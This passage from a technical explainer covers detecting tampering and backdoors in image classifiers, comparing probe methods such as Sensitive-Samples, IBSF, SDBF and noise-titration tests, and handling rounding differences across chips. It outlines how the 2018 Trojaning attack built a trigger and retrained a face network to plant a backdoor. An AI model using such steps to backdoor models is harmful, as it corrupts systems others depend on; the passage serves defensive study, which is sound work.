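For the classifier that started at 98.49% accuracy, at least 1% of answers on test images change after compression, 0.95% after fine-tuning and 1.01% after watermarking. At those rates, a tester needs about 450 to 480 ordinary digits for a 99% chance of detection. The true rates may well be higher, in which case fewer digits would be enough. Accuracy measures only the net effect, so a digit that the altered model newly gets right cancels one that it newly gets wrong, and a digit that goes from one wrong label to another doesn't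 affect accuracy.

The quantized model classified two more digits correctly out of 10,000, so at least 0.02% of the answers changed. If the true rate were that low, the tester would need about 23,000 images like those in the test set to detect the change, more than twice as many as the set contains.

In some cases, the weights changed but no test image changed label. Sending more images of the same kind is then a poor way to detect the change. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen digits changes label, the change rate for such digits is very probably below 0.03%, and even at 0.03%, a 99% chance of detection takes more than 15,000 probes. The usual accuracy check would not detect the change either, because the altered model's accuracy is the same as before.

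An owner who only cares about ordinary digits might not mind a change to the classifier that leaves it just as good at recognizing them. But to detect the change, the tester needs other kinds of images, such as random pixels or images near a decision boundary.

### Faces that no network had learned

For larger networks, Le Merrer and Trédan used the VGGFace2 photographs described earlier with five classifiers: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet. They made the altered versions by setting all weights below a threshold to zero, and used 100 probes in the test.

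This experiment tested compression rather than a backdoor. Raising the threshold removes more weights, so the experimenter can vary the alteration smoothly from almost nothing to a ruined network. Le Merrer and Trédan take the result as evidence that tampering with large models can be detected efficiently. It supports the narrower point that compression can change the answers to faces from outside the training set. The lock company cannot use it to predict how many strangers' faces would change label if someone planted a backdoor.

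In measurements by Hoque and colleagues, compressing a model by setting 5% to 40% of its weights to zero changed the labels of ordinary images almost twice as often as a backdoor did, and over 13 times as often as a targeted change. Compression disturbs weights throughout the network, whereas an attacker can retrain only a few layers and try to keep everything else the same.

By the sample-size formula, 100 probes have a 99% chance of detecting an alteration that changes 4.5% of the labels, but only a 50% chance if it changes 0.7%. The test could therefore miss mild compression and the subtler changes in the table above.

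It is also somewhat unclear what the five networks had been trained to recognise. Their weight counts exactly match those of standard networks in the documentation for Keras, a programming library that supplies models already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. VGG16, for example, has 138,357,544 weights. A version with one output for each of the 8,631 people in VGGFace2's training set would need about 31 million more, because each extra class adds 4,097 weights to the last layer.

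So the networks were probably ordinary object classifiers, which would have to label a face as an object, perhaps "wig" or "sunglasses". The faces would still belong to unseen classes, but Le Merrer and Trédan's reason for expecting consistent answers would be weaker. A good face recogniser has learned to produce similar features for different pictures of one person, whereas an object classifier has not been trained to do this and may respond more to a hat than to the face.

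### An earlier use of outside faces

Le Merrer and Trédan's example of an attack is an altered VGG Face network from an earlier experiment that also used faces from outside the training set. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) ran that experiment, described in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, to show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a published network without having its training data.

They first chose the trigger's position and its shape, such as a small Apple logo. Next they selected a neuron in the network with strong connections to the previous layer, and adjusted the pixels within the logo until that neuron responded strongly. In one example its value rose from 0 to 107. The finished trigger was a colourful patch in the shape of the logo.

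Liu and colleagues also needed a substitute for the missing training photographs, so that retraining wouldn't make the network worse at its normal task. They started with an average of many faces and adjusted its pixels until the network identified it as one particular person with high confidence, then repeated this for every person the network could identify. Most of the resulting images didn't look like the people concerned, but they worked for training. The researchers then retrained the later layers on each image twice, once labelled with that person's name and once with the trigger added and labelled with the attacker's chosen name. The whole process took about three and a half days of computing, nearly all of it spent reconstructing the training images.

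With the Apple logo as trigger, the altered network recognised 75.4% of normal photographs, a loss of 2.6 percentage points. The average loss across all of Liu and colleagues' applications, not just faces, was 2.35%. When the trigger was present, the network gave the attacker's chosen name to 95.5% of photographs of known people and to every photograph of an outsider.

Liu and colleagues also tested the network on trigger-free photographs of people who were not in its training data, taken from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. They evaluated the network's features rather than comparing its labels before and after the attack. A good face network should compute similar features for two photographs of the same person, even if that person was never in the training data. The score is the share of photograph pairs for which the features correctly indicate whether both show the same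 person.

The original network scored 91.6% on people outside its training data. Liu and colleagues altered it in 13 different settings, varying the size, shape and transparency of the trigger and the number of neurons they used. In ten settings the score stayed at 91.6%, and in the other three it was 90.6%, 90.1% and 89.0%. Accuracy on people in the training data fell much more, by about 6 percentage points in most settings and by 22.8 points in the worst one, where the score for people outside the training data dropped by only 1.5.

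A tester who relied on that score would have missed most of these backdoors, possibly because the attack retrains only the later layers. If the features came from an earlier layer, they could not have changed. The score is also coarse, because the features of every out-of-distribution input could shift a little without changing which pairs look alike. Recorded labels might have revealed more, since they also depend on the retrained last layer.

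### Why the steadiest probes can be the least sensitive

Le Merrer and Trédan's argument for using unseen faces depends on stable features. But if a picture gets the same answer despite changes in light or angle, it may also get the same answer despite a small change to the weights, and the comparison would then miss the tampering.

The lock from the earlier example scores one photograph 2 for Anna and 1 for Ben, so Anna leads by 1. Suppose someone alters the weights, lowering Anna's score by 0.2 and raising Ben's by 0.3. Anna still leads by 0.5, so the label stays the same. The same changes in score give the label "Ben" to a second photograph, which originally scored 1.2 for Anna and 1 for Ben. In general, a label changes only when another class gains more on the leading class than the original gap between their scores.

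Changes to the picture can affect labels in the same way. Dimmer light might also lower Anna's score by 0.2 and raise Ben's by 0.3, which would change the second photograph's label but not the first's. A large lead protects a label against both kinds of disturbance. This helps if the probes go through the lock's camera, but it also makes them less sensitive to tampering.

The results are mostly consistent with this, at least for familiar images. The trained classifier recognises ordinary digits reliably, and the backdoor changed only about 5% of their labels. The backdoor changed 46% of the labels for random-pixel images, for which training had not taught the classifier any particular answer.

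Compression can change the labels classifiers give to individual images while barely changing their average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks on ImageNet without compression and another 30 at each of several compression levels. For each test image, they compared the most common label in the uncompressed group with the most common label in a compressed group. With 30% of the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 76.46%, but the most common label changed for 1,819 of the 50,000 images. With 90% removed, average accuracy was 72.60% and the most common label changed for 5,136 images.

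The affected images were hard even for a normal network, which got 39.8% of them right, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample of 1,230 affected and unaffected images. About 44% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, such as two species of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others.

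These are ambiguous images on which a network's top two classes probably have similar scores, so a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. But the experiment compares groups of separately trained networks rather than one network before and after compression, so some of these images would probably have changed label between two groups of normal networks too. A tester therefore cannot use the counts as change rates in the formula, though the contrast between easy and hard images is still informative.

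Liu and colleagues' out-of-distribution images fit the pattern only in part. The score based on their features barely changed, as expected of stable features, but their labels may have been much less stable. In the paper's example, the original network gave two celebrities from outside its training data the names of other people, with probabilities of 33% and 5%. It recognised two people from its training data with probabilities of 98% or more. When the top name has a probability of only 5%, other names probably have similar probabilities, and a small change to the last layer could put one of them first.

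An input can have stable features and still have a label that a small change to the model would alter. For example, photographs of one stranger may all produce nearly identical features, which form a tight cluster. Training has not kept that cluster away from a decision boundary, because the stranger belongs to no known class. If the boundary lies just beyond the cluster, every photograph gets the same name, but a slight shift of the boundary can change the name for all of them. If the features were less stable, the cluster would be wider, and the boundary would have to be further from its centre for all the photographs to get the same name.

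On this view, stable features can even help the tester, because they allow a probe close to a boundary to get a consistent answer through the camera. Probes whose label has a large lead are the least useful, whether the face is known or unknown. The lead should ideally be just large enough for the label to stay the same under ordinary variation in light and angle. The company could look for such faces before installation by photographing several strangers repeatedly and checking the trusted copy's scores. It should count all the photographs of one stranger as roughly a single probe, since their labels would tend to change together.

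If the company can send image files directly to the classifier, it doesn't need this safety margin and can focus its search on the images closest to a boundary.

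## Choosing probes that react to small changes in the weights

Out-of-distribution images that a tester collects may not lie close to a decision boundary. A tester with a trusted copy of the classifier can use its weights to adjust an image until even a small change to those weights would change the image's label. The adjustments are usually too faint to see, and a camera would probably lose them, so the probe has to reach the classifier as an image file.

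### Using the gradient with respect to the weights

In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) present an early method that lets customers who upload a model to a cloud service check later whether the service still runs it. They call their probes Sensitive-Samples.

Let f_c(W, x) be the model's output for class c when it receives picture x, where W is the list of weights. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

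f_c(W + ΔW, x) − f_c(W, x) ≈ g_c(x) · ΔW.

Here g_c(x) is the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With only two weights, a weight change of (0.1, 0.1) changes the output by 0.7 if the gradient is (3, 4), but by only 0.07 if the gradient is (0.3, 0.4).

The tester doesn't know ΔW in advance. For a change of (0.4, −0.3), even the longer gradient gives an output change of zero, because the two effects cancel. But if changes in all directions are equally likely, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. He and colleagues therefore look for a picture that maximises

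S(x) = Σ_c |g_c(x)|².

The method starts from an ordinary picture and repeatedly moves its pixels in the direction that raises S, keeping the pixel values valid and the picture close to the original. Making one probe took 3.2 seconds on average. A real attacker doesn't change the weights in a random direction, so a large gradient makes detection likely but can't guarantee it.

In their experiments, He and colleagues count only the weights of the last layer, on the grounds that all existing attacks had to modify it. If the outputs are probabilities, S then splits into two factors:

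S(x) = (1 + |h|²) · J,

where h is the list of features and J measures how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the scores. J is 0.25 when two classes are tied at 50%, and about 0.0004 when one has 99% and the other 1%. The search therefore favours pictures near a boundary, but it can also raise S by making the features larger. Larger features often increase the top class's lead as well, which is no help to a tester who sees only hard labels.

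### Inactive neurons

Many networks replace every negative value that a neuron computes with zero. A neuron is inactive for a given picture if its output is zero. The next layer multiplies that output by a weight, and the product is zero whether the weight is 0.5 or 5, so the picture cannot reveal a change to that weight. The weights leading into the neuron are also hard to test, because a small change to one of them usually leaves the neuron's value negative and its output at zero. In both cases, the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weight is zero. The extended version of *VerIDeep* (He et al., 2018) gives a proof.

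One probe is rarely enough because it misses changes to the weights of neurons it doesn't activate, and probes that activate the same neurons miss the same changes. He et al. generate 500 candidates, pick the one that activates the most neurons, and then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. When the model had been compressed, this rule reduced the number of probes needed for a 99.9% chance of detection from 29 to 18. Changes to the weights of a neuron that no candidate activates still go undetected.

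### Results of Sensitive-Samples

He et al. tested a face network with a backdoor, two traffic-sign classifiers trained on poisoned data, and a compressed CIFAR-10 classifier. They counted a change as detected if the hard label changed on at least one probe. A single probe detected the backdoor 94% of the time, the two poisoned models 88% and 98% of the time, and the compressed model 51% of the time. Three probes detected the backdoor and both poisoned models at least 99.99% of the time. Eight probes detected the compressed model 99.96% of the time, the basis for the paper's claim of over 99.95% detection with fewer than ten probes.

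The figure for compression is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives eight probes only a 99% chance of detecting it. In that table, reaching 99.9% takes 18 designed probes or 189 ordinary validation images, so the advantage is large either way. In the most favourable comparison, three designed probes were as effective as 309 ordinary images.

Probes also detect tampering more reliably when the model returns more detailed outputs. When the model returned only its top label, one probe missed the face backdoor 5.93% of the time. The miss rate fell to 0.43% when the model also returned that label's probability to two decimal places, and to 0.00% when it returned a ranked list of the top three labels. These were good results for 2019, but later methods react to a wider range of changes.

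### Placing probes where several classes meet

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, aim directly at the decision boundary. Their method, IBSF, makes a picture's K most likely classes as nearly tied as possible. It does this by maximising

H(x) = − Σ_{c in top K} p_c log p_c

while keeping the picture close to the original. For K of three or more, the maximum is a K-way tie in which each class has a probability of 1/K.

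Suppose K classes are exactly tied and an alteration disturbs their scores at random. Each class is then equally likely to score highest, so the label stays the same as the recorded one with probability 1/K. The chance of a changed label is 50% for a two-way tie and 90% for a ten-way tie. Bai and colleagues also prefer large K, but for a different reason. They measure the effect of tampering by the cross-entropy between the outputs before and after, and assume that the expected change in each probability is zero. The expected cross-entropy for a K-way tie is then log K, which grows with K.

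By contrast, the factor J in Sensitive-Samples is larger for a two-way tie (0.25) than for a ten-way tie (0.09). In a ten-way tie, each probability is smaller and moves less when its score changes, even though the order of the classes is easier to change. A tester who sees probabilities may therefore want different probes from one who sees only labels.

Bai and colleagues tested IBSF on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet with six kinds of tampering: two backdoor attacks, compression, a single flipped bit, retraining on one mislabelled picture, and a targeted change to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The last two were generally the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, a single probe detected targeted changes 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. Both rates are lower than a perfect tie would give, probably because the probes are only nearly tied and a targeted change disturbs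 some classes far more than others.

Five probes detected every kind of tampering in every test when K was at least 10 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and at least 8 on ImageNet. The 1,000 tests for each kind of tampering used only ten altered models. Even if all ten are detectable, as many as a quarter of similar alterations could still be undetectable at the 95% confidence level. IBSF took about 4 seconds to make a probe for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 141 seconds for the earlier method, Sensitive-Samples.

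### Steep boundaries

A later method by an overlapping team, *SDBF* (2025), looks for ties at which the scores are also large. It minimises

Var(z) − λ|z|,

where z is the list of the K highest scores and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the scores equal and the second makes them large. Three classes tied at 10 have the same probabilities as three tied at 1. But if an alteration increases all of one class's last-layer weights by 1%, a score of 1 rises by about 0.01 and a score of 10 by about 0.1. The probabilities change more in the second case, which is why the method calls such a boundary steep. The search doesn't have to differentiate a gradient, as Sensitive-Samples does, so it can process many pictures at once.

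On ImageNet, one SDBF probe with K = 10 detected 91% to 96% of the altered models, depending on the type of change. The nine types included fine-tuning, backdoors, quantization, removal of weights and replacement with a different network design. IBSF probes with the same K detected 89% to 95%, and Sensitive-Samples 35% to 91%. SDBF's advantage over IBSF was less than five percentage points for every type of change. If ten classes were exactly tied, a random disturbance would be expected to change the predicted class 90% of the time. Both methods come close to that rate, so most of their gain over Sensitive-Samples seems to come from having many classes nearly tied.

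Adversarial training might weaken the method because it teaches a network to resist small misleading changes to pictures, which smooths its decision boundaries. The SDBF paper tests two large CIFAR-10 networks trained this way and altered by lightly fine-tuning the last layer. The search took slightly longer and detection fell a little at K = 2, but the probes remained effective at larger K. The paper attributes this to adversarial training smoothing the boundary between two classes at a time, without explicitly smoothing the places where three or more meet. It leaves a fuller study to later work.

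### A comparison by another team

Hoque and colleagues tested these methods on the same nine classifiers and six types of alteration that they used for ordinary images. The table gives the change rate for each kind of probe. The last two columns give the sample sizes for ordinary images and SDBF probes, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

| Alteration | Ordinary images | Sensitive-Samples | IBSF | SDBF | Ordinary images for 99% | SDBF probes for 99% |
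|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 0.01% | 15.47% | 21.36% | 1,917 | 20 |
| Targeted change | 0.86% | 18.88% | 13.19% | 18.95% | 534 | 22 |
| Bit flips | 2.33% | 0.03% | 47.24% | 48.01% | 196 | 8 |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 30.61% | 76.25% | 79.42% | 70 | 3 |
| Setting small weights to zero | 11.61% | 9.68% | 61.39% | 62.04% | 38 | 5 |
| Quantization | 21.09% | 18.76% | 61.04% | 66.39% | 20 | 5 |

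IBSF and SDBF probes did better than ordinary images in every row, and by the widest margin where the alteration was subtle. Sensitive-Samples did worse than ordinary images against four of the six alterations. This would happen if its images had large features and the classifier favored one class by a wide margin, though Hoque and colleagues don't test that explanation. Their version of Sensitive-Samples may also differ from the original, because they adapted the published code.

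The rates are far below those in the SDBF experiments, where one probe detected last-layer fine-tuning 91% of the time, compared with 21% here. Detection rates depend on the strength of the alteration as well as the quality of the probe, and part of the gap may arise because Hoque and colleagues kept the alteration very small. They stopped fine-tuning as soon as the prediction for any of a set of test pictures changed. They also wrote their own version of SDBF and averaged over nine classifiers.

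In the same 2026 work, Hoque and colleagues present a method called MAZE. They wanted probes that the operator of an altered model could not easily distinguish from ordinary queries, so they required each probe to have features similar to those of ordinary images and a reasonable lead for its top class. The change rate fell to 7.19%, almost the same as the 7.10% for ordinary images, and 26% of attempts produced no modified image.

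*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), another successor, tests language models instead of classifiers. It finds tied inputs without access to the weights by sending random inputs several times at the lowest randomness setting and keeping those that get more than one answer. This wouldn't work on an image classifier that gives the same answer every time, so a tester with only black-box access would have to search for the decision boundary by changing the image.

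### The missing comparison with unseen classes

He and colleagues compare their probes with ordinary validation images, and Bai and colleagues compare theirs with two earlier kinds of designed probe, so neither comparison includes pictures of unseen classes. The ImageNet results for SDBF cover only designed probes, and the ordinary images in Hoque and colleagues' test show classes the models had learned.

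It is therefore unclear how much better a designed probe works than a photograph of a stranger. A rough comparison with random pixels is possible. In Le Merrer and Trédan's work, a backdoor changed the labels of 46% of random-pixel images. The 79% for SDBF in the table is higher, but it comes from different networks and a different backdoor.

The two approaches can also be combined. The formulas for IBSF and SDBF don't require the starting picture to show a known class, although these experiments all start from ordinary pictures. The lock company could start from photographs of strangers, which may already be closer to a tie and need less adjustment, but it would have to test this.

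### The same weights on a different processor

Like Le Merrer and Trédan, He et al. rule out false alarms by assuming a deterministic model. They say zero false alarms are guaranteed, but they ran their experiments on a single server. The lock company, however, may record the model's answers on an office computer and then test locks that contain a different chip.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a sum that should equal exactly 1. Nvidia's A100 graphics processor returned 0.99999994 and its H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two chips group the additions differently. Such differences rarely change a classifier's label, because the highest-scoring class usually leads the next by far more than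 the rounding error.

Even a single graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) found that this can shift the decision boundary of a simple classifier, although inputs far enough from the boundary always kept their label.

*iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) searched for pictures whose label depends on the processor. It ran the same networks with the same software on four families of Intel and AMD processors. The search moved a picture towards a decision boundary in ever smaller steps, until the top two probabilities differed by less than about one millionth. It then continued on all the processors until one family gave a different label from the rest.

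This worked for 70.5% of 400 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and 28.25% of 400 from CIFAR-10. In one example, the network identified a picture as a shirt with 95.59% confidence. After the adjustments, an AMD processor still returned "shirt", with a probability of 50.00011%, while two older Intel designs returned "coat", with 49.99996%. Each processor family gave the same answers every time, so the assumption that the model is deterministic held within each family but not across families.

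The search deliberately looked for pictures that a tester would want to avoid, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates. It found none for ImageNet in a reasonable time. The pictures also relied on very finely adjusted pixel values, whereas an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Schlögl and colleagues write that their pictures would have more uses if they survived this rounding. Probes saved as ordinary files will therefore seldom land in such a narrow gap by chance. Schlögl and colleagues did not test graphics processors, but *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) later applied the idea to identifying the equipment that runs a model, again using only the predicted class.

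### Keeping a margin

Rounding differences create the same trade-off as changes in light or angle: the more sensitive the probe, the more harmless differences it will report.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measured how often harmless changes in how the system ran the model altered the labels from text classifiers that used 16-bit numbers. The changes altered 30.6% of labels when the top two probabilities were less than one percentage point apart, but only 0.18% when they were at least 25 points apart. Labels also changed more often in a task with five possible answers than in one with two, even though the scores moved only about half as much. This could be a problem for probes that give ten classes nearly equal probabilities.

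The same work gives a rule for choosing a margin. If no probability moves by more than d, the leading class can lose at most d and its rival can gain at most d. The label can therefore change only if the original gap between them is 2d or less. The company can run its trusted copy on every approved type of chip, find the largest movement for each probe, and keep only probes whose gap is clearly more than twice that movement. This works even if the locks return only hard labels, because the company can read the probabilities from its own copy.

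How many sensitive probes the gap requirement excludes depends on the numerical precision. In the shirt example, the probability of "shirt" moved by roughly 0.00015 percentage points between processors. A gap of 0.1 points would be more than 300 times as large as twice that movement, and the picture would still be very close to a tie. With 16-bit arithmetic, the company might need a gap of several points, which would exclude many of the most sensitive probes.

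Another remedy is to require more than one changed label before raising the alarm. Suppose the company uses 20 independent probes, each with a 1% chance of changing label because of a lock's chip. If one changed label is enough, 18% of unaltered locks will raise a false alarm. If two are needed, only 1.7% will. But for an alteration that changes 21% of the probes, like the last-layer fine-tuning in the table, requiring two lowers the chance of detection from 99.2% to 94.7%. Using 29 probes restores it to 99% and increases the false alarm rate to 3.4%.

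That calculation treats each lock's errors as independent, but a thousand locks with the same chip would probably all change the same labels. Recording a separate set of answers for each type of chip would handle this better than a tolerance. Schlögl and colleagues found that each processor family was consistent, which supports this approach for ordinary processors. On a graphics processor, the order of the additions may vary, so the company should run each probe several times before accepting it. If a label later changes, sending the probe again can help identify the cause. A label that switches back and forth suggests rounding, while one that stays changed could be due to either the weights or the chip.

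### Authorised compression and updates

Authorised updates can change the answers too. Experience with commercial language models suggests that updates are common and that operators don't always explain them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 such services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One provider replied that it made changes regularly but could not share details of the suspected ones.

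In Hoque and colleagues' test, quantization changed the labels of 66% of SDBF probes and a targeted attack changed 19%, so raising the tolerance enough to accept the authorised quantization would also let the attack through. The number of changed labels measures how much the model's behaviour has changed near its decision boundaries, and a harmless alteration can change it more than a harmful one.

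Some researchers try to design probes that ignore routine processing. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues generate probes intended to distinguish accidental modification from malicious tampering. These could be useful to an owner who cares only about damage, but they would not suit the lock company if it also wants to know about a contractor's unapproved compression, because they might be designed to ignore that kind of change.

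If the company knows about an update in advance, it can apply the authorised quantization to its trusted copy, check the result, and record the new copy's answers on each approved type of chip. It should also generate new probes, because a picture whose top two classes had almost equal scores before the update may have a large gap between them afterwards. When a supplier provides the update as a finished file, the company first has to decide whether that file is sound.

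## Signs of a backdoor in the answers to unfamiliar images

Someone who buys a finished classifier, or receives an update as a finished file, has no recorded answers to compare it with, so they can only check whether it is sound. One way is to send it a large batch of unfamiliar pictures and count how often it chooses each class. Jin (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, calls this output-distribution-based detection. It doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it relies on the observation that a backdoored model's answers tend towards one class.

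### Why a backdoor might attract unfamiliar images

In the earlier example, a classifier learns to label fruit and vegetables "horse". The attacker only cares about those images, but training has to find weights that give "horse" the highest score for pictures that look nothing like horses. One way is to learn a general rule that raises the score for "horse" whenever no other class fits. A chair or a lamp would then also be labeled "horse". The class would work much like the "garbage" class that some designers add on purpose, except that it would still contain the real horses.

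Triggers that an attacker adds to a picture could have a similar effect, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) express this in terms of the last layer. Let h be the features of an ordinary picture and δ the change that the trigger makes to them. The attacker's target class t beats class j on the picture with the trigger if

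(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0.

Here w_t and w_j are the last-layer weights of the two classes, and b_t and b_j are their biases. If the picture shows class j, the first term is negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by pointing w_t in the direction of δ, which mainly affects pictures with the trigger. It can also raise b_t, which increases the target's score on every picture. That increase could determine the label of an unfamiliar picture, where the top class may lead by only a small margin.

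Maps of decision boundaries support the idea that the target class takes up more space. *Model X-ray* (2024) maps the labels around three sample pictures, much as Somepalli and colleagues did. In the backdoored models, a large area with the target label surrounded the three samples.

### Counts from clean and poisoned classifiers

Berta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for semantic backdoors. They poisoned one randomly chosen class in each of 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers and trained another 14 without poisoning. The poison was a group of related classes, such as fruit and vegetables, from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups. They did the same with Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using another ImageNet class as poison. They never used as poison the unfamiliar class that a clean model was already most likely to confuse with the attacked class.

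They then showed the classifiers unfamiliar pictures and counted how many were assigned to each class. For the poisoned models, they left out the kind of picture that activated the backdoor. For example, they tested a CIFAR-10 model with a fruit backdoor on pictures from the other 19 groups. Many of the poisoned models still assigned such pictures to the poisoned class, which acted "almost like an OOD-detector class". The backdoor therefore affected pictures well beyond the kind used to plant it. However, the test pictures came from the same collection as the poison, so they shared its size and general style. The effect might be weaker for other kinds of unfamiliar image.

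The clean models' counts were uneven too, with many kinds of unfamiliar picture assigned to some classes and few to others. *DECK* (2022) found that clean models often contain natural backdoors whose colours resemble those of the target class, which suggests that the models rely too much on colour. This may explain the uneven counts, since a network that recognises a class mainly by a green background could assign many unrelated pictures with green in them to that class.

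The following counts are invented. They show how two classifiers might label the same 1,000 unfamiliar pictures.

| Class | Clean classifier | Classifier with a backdoor in "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 310 | 230 |
| Cat | 140 | 100 |
| Frog | 120 | 90 |
| Deer | 100 | 70 |
| Dog | 90 | 60 |
| Aeroplane | 80 | 60 |
| Truck | 60 | 45 |
| Horse | 40 | 290 |
| Ship | 35 | 30 |
| Car | 25 | 25 |

A simple rule that flags any classifier in which one class is more than two standard deviations above the expected average of about 100 pictures would flag both the clean and the poisoned classifier. The clean classifier's ten counts have a standard deviation of 79, which puts "bird" 2.7 standard deviations above the average. In the poisoned classifier, "horse" is only 2.3 above, so no stricter threshold would catch the poisoned classifier without also flagging the clean one.

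The two columns are easy to tell apart because "horse" rises from 40 to 290. But a tester with only the right-hand column doesn't know that "horse" should get about 40. Finding that out requires clean models trained on the same data, which Berta and colleagues use in their actual detection method. They don't report how well the counts alone would detect a backdoor.

For object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, the class frequencies in the training data can serve as the reference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) that backdoors shifted the detectors' preliminary class counts away from those frequencies, even on clean images. They used this shift to classify 288 models with an average accuracy of 97%.

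An attacker can also plant a backdoor in every class, so that none stands out. Berta and colleagues tried this against SODA, a detector that scores each class and looks for an outlier. SODA bases its scores on an analysis of causes inside the network, not on counts of unfamiliar images, but both methods share this weakness. On CIFAR-10 models with strong adversarial training, SODA classified 23 of 28 correctly when the poisoned models had one backdoor each, but only 17 when they had ten. Guessing would get 14 right on average.

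### Random noise as a probe

Random noise is easier to obtain than pictures of unfamiliar objects. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) described an early method based on it in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*. They added increasing amounts of noise to pictures and tracked the class scores. The scores barely moved in a clean network, but in a network with a backdoor they drifted towards the attacker's target class, which Erichson and colleagues call a "sink".

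Weak noise doesn't cause this drift. To a first approximation, a small random change in the pixels is as likely to raise a class's score as to lower it, so the average change is zero. The drift appears only when the noise is strong enough for that approximation to fail.

The test gives each network a titration score. For noise with standard deviation σ, this is the share of noisy inputs on which the network's largest probability exceeds a threshold, such as 95%. Pure noise gave nearly the same scores as noise added to pictures, so the tester needs no data. The table shows results for pure noise and a threshold of 95%. The trigger was a small square in one corner.

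| Network and dataset | σ | Clean network | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 4 | 11% | 66–97% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19% | 94–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% | 99–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 44–99.9% |

Each test took less than two seconds. With a faint watermark across the whole picture as the trigger, every backdoored network scored 100%.

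The gaps are large, but each row has only one clean network, so the table can't show how often the test would wrongly flag a clean one. Erichson and colleagues also chose each σ after seeing where the clean and backdoored networks differed most. A tester with one suspect file can't make that comparison. They could try many noise levels, but would still need to know how a clean network of that design responds. A clean ResNet-18 also gave more confident answers to strong noise early in its training, so an undertrained network might look suspicious.

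Noise with a standard deviation of 10 or 100 is also impractical because it would not fit in an ordinary image file. The triggers in these experiments added between 0.5 and 2 to the pixel values, which suggests that the whole pixel range was only a few units wide. If the tester cut the noise off at the darkest and brightest allowed values, it would resemble the random black-and-white pixels that Le Merrer and Trédan used, and the scores might change.

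### Clean networks and noise

The titration score measures confidence, regardless of which class the network predicts. Counting labels instead could produce many false alarms, because even a clean classifier can favor one class on unfamiliar images. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) sent a million random-noise images to a clean digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy to see what patterns it associates with each class. The classifier labelled most of the images "8". They suggest that this is because an 8 has much in common with other digits.

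Networks trained on ImageNet gave even more lopsided answers. Borji and Lin tested several of them on a million random images made from faint stripe-like patterns. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put all the images into one of their 1,000 classes, and DenseNet-201 used only two. ResNet-152 gave the second most varied answers of the seven networks compared, but assigned no images to 564 classes. The images were much smaller than the ones the networks were trained on, which may have made the answers more uniform. These were ordinary public networks, and a rule that treats one dominant class as a sign of a backdoor would flag nearly all of them.

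The drift towards a constant output that Kang and colleagues found could explain this, because every image would get the label of whichever class is slightly ahead in that output. With ten classes, that class could have a probability of only 11%. In the pattern Erichson and colleagues found in backdoored networks, one class gets every label with a probability of 99%. The softmax output would distinguish these two cases, but the hard labels would be the same in both.

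Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, do count labels, but they also add strong noise to the output of every layer inside the network, which requires white-box access. They report that the backdoored networks then gave almost every input the target label, while the clean ones spread their answers over more classes. Their "benign score" is

(1 − p_max) · s_rest / s_all,

where p_max is the share of answers that go to the most common class, s_all is the standard deviation of all the classes' shares, and s_rest is the same without the most common class. Clean networks scored 0.31 to 0.58 on average, depending on the dataset, and backdoored ones 0.00 to 0.10.

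Ren and Li set the threshold empirically and report 100% detection. The scores separate backdoored from clean classifiers only when the target class receives nearly all the answers. For the invented counts above, the formula gives 0.33 for the clean classifier and 0.49 for the poisoned one, although the poisoned one should score lower. The target class was less dominant in small networks. On traffic signs, backdoored networks with nine convolutional layers scored 0.003, but those with six scored 0.25, close to the 0.31 of the clean CIFAR-100 networks.

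### Random features instead of images

Two papers from May 2026, by overlapping teams, present much faster tests that don't judge a model by its answers to images. Head Random Probing, or HTell, sends random numbers straight into the prediction head, the last layer or layers of the network, which turn features into class scores. The tester must therefore be able to run the head separately from the rest of the network. Someone who can only send pictures to a door lock can't do this.

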